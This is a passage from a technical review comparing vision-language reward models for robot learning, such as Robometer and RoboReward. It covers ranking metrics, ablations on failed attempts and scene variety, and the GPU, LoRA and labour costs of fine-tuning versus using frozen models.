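Robometer's VOC was slightly higher in the unseen scenes, but the videos from those scenes may be easier to put in order. VOC also rose for GVL, the frozen shuffled-frame method, which had no robot-specific training on either set. Unfamiliarity could therefore still have hurt Robometer's performance. Measuring how much a new scene hurts performance would require the same tasks and quality of execution in both sets.

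Kendall's tau is more informative because it measures whether failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task receive final scores in the right order. If there are no ties, Robometer's tau of 0.64 means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly, compared with about 75% for RoboReward 4B. The set of familiar scenes has no corresponding figure because all its failures are simulated.

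On RoboReward's own benchmark, the 8B model was much more accurate than the 4B model, but it was slightly worse at ranking attempts in the unseen scenes. Higher accuracy on familiar datasets may therefore not mean better rankings in a new workshop. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both RoboReward models, because *Robometer* applied them to individual frames, but Lee and colleagues trained them to grade episodes.

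Results for the separate scenes show how much VOC can hide:

| Scene | Robot type in training data | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC, Franka arm | Yes | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| USC, xArm | Yes | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MIT, Franka arm | Yes | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| USC, two Koch arms | No | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| USC, two Trossen arms | No | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Dallas, SO-101 arm | No | 0.92 | 0.87 |

VOC is above 0.9 everywhere, but tau ranges from 0.48 to 0.87. Average tau is almost the same for robots in the training data (0.65) and robots outside it (0.64). Task difficulty and the kinds of failure may therefore matter more here than whether the robot is familiar, although six scenes are too few to settle this.

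Across the six scenes, Robometer chose the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks, but chose the better attempt in only 82.5% of pairs showing the same task. It was thus much better at recognising the task in a new scene than at judging how well the robot had done it.

The developers also used Robometer to train a robot in a cluttered scene. A Franka arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, and the reward model's output determined when an episode counted as a success. After 10,000 steps, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. During training, RoboReward labelled 45 failures as successes and correctly identified six successes, while Robometer labelled no failures as successes and correctly identified 18 successes. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object.

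In a two-part task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave a score of 5 when the corn had landed beside the pot. Robometer can also overrate failures. Luo and colleagues found that it often did so when the robot opened the wrong drawer. Its lack of errors with the bowl may not carry over to scenes where the right and wrong objects look alike.

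### More scenes or more failures

The ablations, in which researchers remove one part of the training at a time, provide more evidence for the value of failures than for the value of scenes. Lee and colleagues trained their 4B model on three versions of the data:

| Training data | Error, all examples | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
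| Without clipped or relabelled videos | 1.45 | 0.80 |

All three versions include the original Open X videos, so the last model still learned from the same broad range of robots and scenes, but its error was higher than that of the model without fine-tuning (1.03). The only failed attempts in its training data came from RoboArena, and every Open X video had a grade of 5. This mix may have taught the model to treat appearance as a clue to success and give high grades to anything that did not look like RoboArena.

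The artificial failures help partly because the benchmark's Open X failures come from the same two methods. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, adding artificial ones to the training data made no difference. But the RoboArena training set already included real failures of that kind, so this result doesn't show how useful artificial failures are in a workshop with no recorded failures.

Robometer's ablation avoids this problem by testing on real attempts in the six unseen scenes. The figures below are averages.

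| Training | Kendall's tau | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Preferences added | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts also added | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first gain came from comparing existing videos with rewound ones and with videos of other tasks, which required no new recordings. Adding recorded failures brought a further gain, but it may not come entirely from the failures, because those recordings also contain additional scenes and robots.

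Leaving rewound videos out of the full training mix lowered tau from 0.64 to 0.48, while leaving out the different-task pairs lowered it only to 0.56. The rewound videos helped the model rank real failures here, despite Liang and colleagues' objection to reversed videos.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of training on failures. The developers trained Robometer on 1,709 successful attempts in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, and tested it on other LIBERO tasks. Adding preferences raised tau from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failures from the same simulator raised it to 0.92. The failures in both the training and test sets came from adding noise to a demonstrator's actions, so the test failures were probably easier to recognise than new kinds of failure would be.

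The effect of more scenes is less certain. When Robometer trained on the full set instead of RoboReward's 45,072 examples, tau in the unseen scenes rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but the full set has more robots and failures as well as more scenes. Training on the full set without its failed attempts gave a tau of only 0.51, lower than training on RoboReward's much smaller set, which includes failures. So the number of videos alone cannot explain Robometer's advantage.

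Informal evidence suggests that varied backgrounds help. In early tests, the developers found that training only on Epic-Kitchens, a collection of videos of people cooking, improved predictions for robots, but training on EgoDex, another collection of human videos, did not. They suggest that the clutter and variety of the kitchens may explain the difference. A stronger test would keep the number of videos and the share of failures fixed and vary only the number of laboratories the videos come from.

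Broad data was also not enough without a suitable pretrained model. The developers trained ReWiND, a much smaller network, on the same million trajectories, and its ranking in the unseen scenes was no better than chance (tau of 0.01).

### Large Reward Models without failed attempts

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used 20 robot collections from Open X-Embodiment, two collections of people handling objects and two simulators, but no failed attempts. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each episode and labelled them from 0 to 1 by their position in time. They then fine-tuned three separate 8B models. One estimates progress, one detects whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they also trained the progress model's image network.

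The gains in accuracy were small. The progress model's average error fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and accuracy at recognising completion rose from 69.2% to 69.4%. The progress model was still imprecise. Always answering 0.5 would be useless as a reward, but it would give an error of only 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, as the training frames were.

The models had no training data from ManiSkill3, the simulator Wu and colleagues used to test them. A policy that started with a 55.6% success rate reached 58.9% when trained with the new progress model, 57.4% with Robometer and 60.7% with the simulator's own reward. Each result comes from one trained policy, and the standard deviation between evaluations was about one to three points, so the results don't establish a reliable ranking. Robometer also had an advantage because its training set includes 71,614 trajectories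 from the ManiSkill simulator.

The results on real robots were better. For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts by an existing policy and scored them with the progress model. They then retrained the policy to imitate the high-scoring attempts. The table shows success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Qwen3-VL, not fine-tuned | Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
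| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull out a tissue | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Scores from the original VLM made the policy worse on two tasks, while scores from the fine-tuned model improved it on all four. So training on varied successes can make a score more reliable even when the training data includes no failures. But choosing among 60 recorded attempts is a less demanding test of a score than reinforcement learning.

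### Adapting a broad model to a new workplace

A broadly trained model still makes mistakes in new scenes. *Robometer* reports a test in which its model had to detect failures among 100 attempts at seven tasks, all in scenes missing from the training data. Averaged across the tasks, the model detected 77% of the failures and correctly passed 70% of the successes. For folding a towel, those rates were 54% and 56%, hardly better than guessing. *Robometer* warns that rare or task-specific failures may be missing from the training data, and that the model cannot tell whether a grip is secure until the result becomes visible.

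Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models again for the robots they trained. The policies trained with Robometer also used the model unchanged. But its developers fine-tuned it on another dataset, RoboFAC, which has 10,722 trajectories covering 16 tasks and 53 scenes. About 94% of the trajectories are simulated, and most show failures.

| Model | VOC | Kendall's tau |
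|---|---|---|
| Robometer, unchanged | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL, fully fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Robometer, small adapters trained on RoboFAC | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Robometer, fully fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Before fine-tuning, Robometer did worse on RoboFAC than in the six unseen scenes, so a broad training set does not guarantee the same accuracy everywhere. Training small LoRA adapters and the output layers raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from about 72% to 89%, again assuming no ties. Updating all the weights added little. The original Qwen3-VL, trained on the same data, learned to order frames but was barely better than chance at ranking attempts.

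Broad training and local fine-tuning thus worked best together. In a new workplace, a team could first test the unchanged model on recorded successes and failures, and train adapters only if it ranks them poorly. But RoboFAC is a large dataset, so these results don't show how many local recordings would be enough. The developers also didn't train a robot with the fine-tuned model, so we don't know how much the better ranking would improve a policy.

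## What domain alignment costs

Sontakke and colleagues ruled out fine-tuning for RoboCLIP because vision-language models often have billions of parameters, but the one they used, S3D, has only 8.8 million. The shortage of data was a bigger obstacle, because a network fine-tuned on their one demonstration per task in Franka Kitchen would probably overfit.

The argument deserves a separate test for larger models, because their memory, computation and data requirements have different remedies.

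### Memory and low-rank adaptation

Training every weight with Adam, a widely used optimisation method, takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how changing the weight would affect the loss
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients and their squares

A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 GB, while S3D's video network needs 0.14 GB. Training also has to store intermediate results for each clip, which take more memory with longer clips or larger batches. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB, so full fine-tuning of the larger model takes at least two of them, or software that moves some of the data off the GPU.

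Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as W.

Restricting the possible corrections reduces the number of weights. With a rank of 1, for example, B might be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and every row of such a product is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but adds weights.

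B normally starts at zero, so the model's scores are unchanged when training begins. After training, a developer can add BA to W, and scoring then takes no more computation than before. A team with several workshops can instead keep one copy of the large model and a small set of adapters for each workshop.

The table compares LoRA with full fine-tuning and with a small projection head for a model with 8 billion weights. It assumes 40 million adapter weights and 560,000 head weights. The head figure is about right for two heads of the size Fu and colleagues used, if each frozen embedding has 1,024 numbers.

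| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Projection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | – | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Trained weights, gradients and optimiser | 128 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.01 GB |
| Total before intermediate results | 128 GB | 16.6 GB | 16 GB |

With short clips and small batches, LoRA could fit on a 24 GB card such as the RTX 3090 in Fu and colleagues' workstation. *Robometer* reports that one GPU is enough to adapt its 4-billion-parameter model. Limited memory is therefore a weak reason to rule out fine-tuning in general, though it is a good reason to avoid full fine-tuning on a single small machine.

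### Computation for training and scoring

A model processes images and text as tokens, each representing a small piece of the input. As a rule of thumb, passing one token through the model takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per weight, because calculating the gradients adds about four.

If each clip and its instruction take up 1,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-weight model once on a million clips requires

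6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Using the frozen model to score a million robot steps, with one clip per step, requires

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A frozen model that scores every step uses as much computation over three million steps as training on a million clips would.

LoRA reduces memory use more than computation. It skips computing gradients for the frozen weights but still has to backpropagate through the whole model, so training computation falls only to about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A projection head can need much less computation, because a developer can run each clip through the large model once, store the embeddings, and train the head on them as often as necessary.

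With 128-step episodes, as in RoboCLIP, a million steps make up about 7,800 episodes. Scoring one clip from each takes 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations, 128 times fewer than scoring every step, but it gives less frequent feedback. Scoring every tenth step would be a compromise, taking 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

GPU rental prices vary by provider and contract. The estimates below assume a data-centre GPU that costs $3 per hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a dollar buys 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

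| Work for an 8-billion-weight model | Operations | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 1 million clips | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 33 hours | $100 |
| Score 1 million steps | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours | $33 |
| Score 1 million steps, once per episode | 1.25 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes | $0.26 |

The assumed speed is optimistic because reading video files and processing small batches can leave a GPU idle much of the time. At a tenth of the assumed speed, every cost in the table would be ten times higher. Longer videos also need more tokens, and a model that generates an explanation before its score has to run again for each token it generates.

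On a real robot, the GPU is often idle while the arm moves. One of *Robometer*'s online training runs took 10,000 steps in about 45 minutes, or nearly four steps per second. At 1,000 tokens per score, scoring every step with its model would take about three and a half minutes of GPU time, but renting the GPU for the full 45 minutes would cost $2.25 regardless of how often it produced a score. Scoring once per episode therefore saves much more in a fast simulator, or when several robots share a GPU, than with a single arm.

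### What the reported methods would cost

Few of the papers report GPU-hours, but Fu and colleagues do. A run of their method, FuRL, took an average of 3 hours when the policy received the simulator's state and 6.5 hours when it received images. These times cover all of the policy's training, not just the two small heads. If an RTX 3090 rents for $0.50 per hour, one run costs $1.50 to $3.25. Their main experiment, with five runs on each of ten tasks, comes to about 150 GPU-hours, or $75.

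For other methods, the training cost can be roughly estimated from the amount of data and the size of the model. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward for three passes over 45,072 examples. Assuming 1,000 tokens per video, their 8-billion-weight version took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $14. Five times as many tokens would raise the cost to about $70. They still needed nearly the full 128 GB of memory because they trained the language model, which holds most of the weights.

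Methods that leave the weights unchanged also use computation. Gumbsch and colleagues search for a better instruction in ten runs of 100 steps each. If every step tests the instruction on 150 short clips, the search requires 150,000 judgments. With their 8-billion-weight judge, this takes about as much computation as training the same model on 50,000 clips. But the search needs only enough memory to run the models, and the developer does not have to set up training.

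Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for ten million steps per run and scored every step, using four RTX A6000 GPUs for rendering and scoring. The image network of their largest CLIP model has about 1.8 billion weights and divides each picture into 257 tokens, so scoring one run took roughly 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Scoring eight tasks with four random seeds each would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about six times as many as training an 8-billion-weight model on a million clips.

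The table puts these estimates together. All except FuRL's use the assumed data-centre GPU.

| Method | Data | Reported hardware | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuRL, one run | The robot's own attempts | One RTX 3090, 3 to 6.5 hours | $1.50 to $3.25 |
| Instruction search, one task | 3 to 10 demonstrations | – | $5 |
| *Robometer* adapters, ten passes | 10,722 trajectories | One GPU | $4 |
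| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 45,072 examples | – | $14 |
| Frozen CLIP, one humanoid run | No training data | Four RTX A6000s for rendering and scoring | $20 |

The figure of ten passes is an assumption, since *Robometer* does not specify it. The table also leaves out failed experiments and searches for good settings, which can multiply the cost many times. Still, none of these amounts is large compared with the price of a robot arm. The frozen model's run has the highest estimate because it scores ten million images.

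### When a larger frozen model costs more

Instead of fine-tuning a small model, a developer can use a larger frozen one. This avoids the cost of training but makes every score more expensive. Suppose the small model has n weights and trains on D clips, counting repeated passes, while the large model has N weights. If both process k tokens per clip, then after Q scores the large model has used more computation when

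2NkQ > 6nkD + 2nkQ.

The number of tokens cancels out, which leaves

Q > 3nD / (N − n).

RoboReward's 8-billion-weight model processed 135,216 clips during training. It would therefore have to produce about 51,000 scores before its total compute, including training, fell below that of a frozen model with 72 billion weights. A single simulator run can easily exceed this number if every step is scored. With one score per 70-step episode, reaching it would take about 3.5 million steps. Lee and colleagues trained each real-robot policy for only 6,000 steps, so they would have needed nearly 600 runs of that length.

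The larger model also takes more memory. Storing its 72 billion frozen weights requires 144 GB, more than the 128 GB needed to train all the smaller model's weights.

A larger model does not necessarily give better scores either. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the frozen 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL had an average grading error of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward and 0.89 for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL. The larger model is from an earlier generation, so size was not the only difference. The benchmark's labels also somewhat favour RoboReward.

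For models that use only some of their weights for each token, n and N in the formula should count only the weights in use. For example, the Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion weights uses about 3 billion at a time, so it needs less computation per token than the 8-billion-weight model, though it needs more memory.

Rocamonde and colleagues found that the humanoid learned to kneel only when their largest CLIP model supplied the reward. Using the next largest model, whose image network has about 0.63 billion weights, would have saved enough computation over ten million scores to fine-tune it on about 6.4 million images. Avoiding the computation of fine-tuning would therefore have been a poor reason to choose the larger model. They did not try fine-tuning the smaller model, so it is unknown whether this would have made up for its size.

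A commercial model can be cheaper when few episodes need scoring. Each of Lee and colleagues' robot runs contained at least 86 episodes. At 1,000 tokens per episode and $10 per million tokens, scoring 86 episodes would cost $0.86. GPT-5 mini was almost as accurate as RoboReward on their benchmark, although they did not use it to train a robot.

### Demonstrations, labels and robot time

Recording data on a real arm usually costs more than processing it. If an attempt takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, and the operator costs $30 per hour, each attempt costs $1. The table applies this price to the amounts of data used by methods covered earlier. Several of these methods used simulators, so the table shows what the same number of real recordings would cost.

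| Amount of data | Attempts | Cost on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| One RoboCLIP demonstration | 1 | $1 |
| Demonstrations for one instruction search | 10 | $10 |
| Roy and colleagues' fine-tuning set | 132 | $132 |
| Luo and colleagues' check for overrated failures | 120 to 512 | $120 to $512 |
| Adapt2Reward's videos for one task | 560 | $560 |
| The set used to adapt *Robometer* | 10,722 | $10,722 |

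In the last row, labour would cost over 2,000 times as much as the estimated computation. At the same price, the million trajectories in *Robometer*'s original training set would cost about $1 million. Its developers avoided most of this cost by combining existing collections. They still had to inspect ten trajectories from each source to find when the task was finished, because some operators kept recording after that.

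A good demonstration requires a skilled person to guide the arm through the task, whereas a robot can produce failures by running its initial policy. A person still has to reset the scene and, if the labels need more detail than success or failure, decide how far each attempt got. In a simulator, a program can usually do all of this, so fine-tuning takes much less human work.

Artificial labels can replace some of the labour. Lee and colleagues relabelled and clipped existing videos, so they needed no new recordings. But they describe making the labels as resource-intensive and too slow to do during reinforcement learning. The trained model uses fewer resources because it gives a grade without repeating that process.

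People then checked the test set. At 30 seconds for each of its 2,831 final examples, the work would have taken about 24 hours and cost roughly $700, or 50 times the estimate for training the model. The real total was higher because the reviewers also examined examples that are not in the final set.

Evaluation can limit even a method that needs no robot data. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote that the cost of human evaluation kept them from more thoroughly studying goal-baseline regularization, their correction for CLIP rewards.

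Alternatively, a person can give the reward directly. At five seconds per judgment, grading 86 episodes takes about seven minutes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, human grades also led to better policies than RoboReward did. If a person already resets the scene after each episode, an automatic success judgment saves little labour. It saves much more when the robot can reset the scene itself, when one person supervises several robots, or when the policy needs a score at every step.

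Fine-tuning also delays the start of robot training. Recording 500 attempts at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, or two working days. A frozen model can start scoring immediately, but inaccurate scores may waste more robot time later.

### How many tasks justify one adaptation

A developer can spread the cost of fine-tuning over every task that uses the resulting model. Let A be the one-time cost of recordings, labels, computation and an engineer's time. Let f be the remaining cost per task with a frozen model and its cheaper corrections, and t the cost per task with the fine-tuned model. For K tasks, fine-tuning is cheaper when

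A + Kt < Kf,

or

K > A / (f − t).

If f is no larger than t, fine-tuning never saves money.

Suppose a team spends $500 on 500 labelled attempts, $480 on a day of an engineer's time and $20 on computation. With the frozen model, each task costs $150 for a demonstration, human checks and supervised robot time. With the fine-tuned model, it costs $50. The break-even point is then

1,000 / (150 − 50) = 10 tasks.

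Cutting computation to zero would lower this only to 9.8 tasks, while halving the number of recordings would lower it to 7.5. This team would benefit much more from methods that need fewer labelled attempts than from cheaper GPUs.

Fine-tuning may also fail to improve the score. If it works with probability p and the team otherwise returns to the cheaper method, the break-even point becomes

K > A / (p(f − t)).

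If the chance of success is 50%, the team needs 20 tasks instead of 10. Testing the frozen model first can reveal a problem that fine-tuning is unlikely to solve, such as a camera with no view of the drawer.

K should count only the tasks the team completes before it has to adapt the model again. If a new camera or lighting makes the score unreliable after six tasks, the team will have spent $1,000 to save $600. Training on varied lighting and camera positions costs more at first, but can be worthwhile if it keeps the model reliable for longer.

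The rule applies only when the robot can learn the task with either method. If it never learns with the frozen model's score, f has no realistic value. The team then has to compare fine-tuning with other ways of getting a reward, such as a sensor on the drawer, and decide whether the task is worth the expense.

Using a reward model that others have trained on robot data brings A close to zero, but its scores may not suit the new scene. When Gumbsch and colleagues compared reward models on four Meta-World tasks, policies trained with RoboReward achieved no meaningful success. Policies trained with an ordinary Qwen3-VL model of the same size did much better after the search for a clearer instruction.
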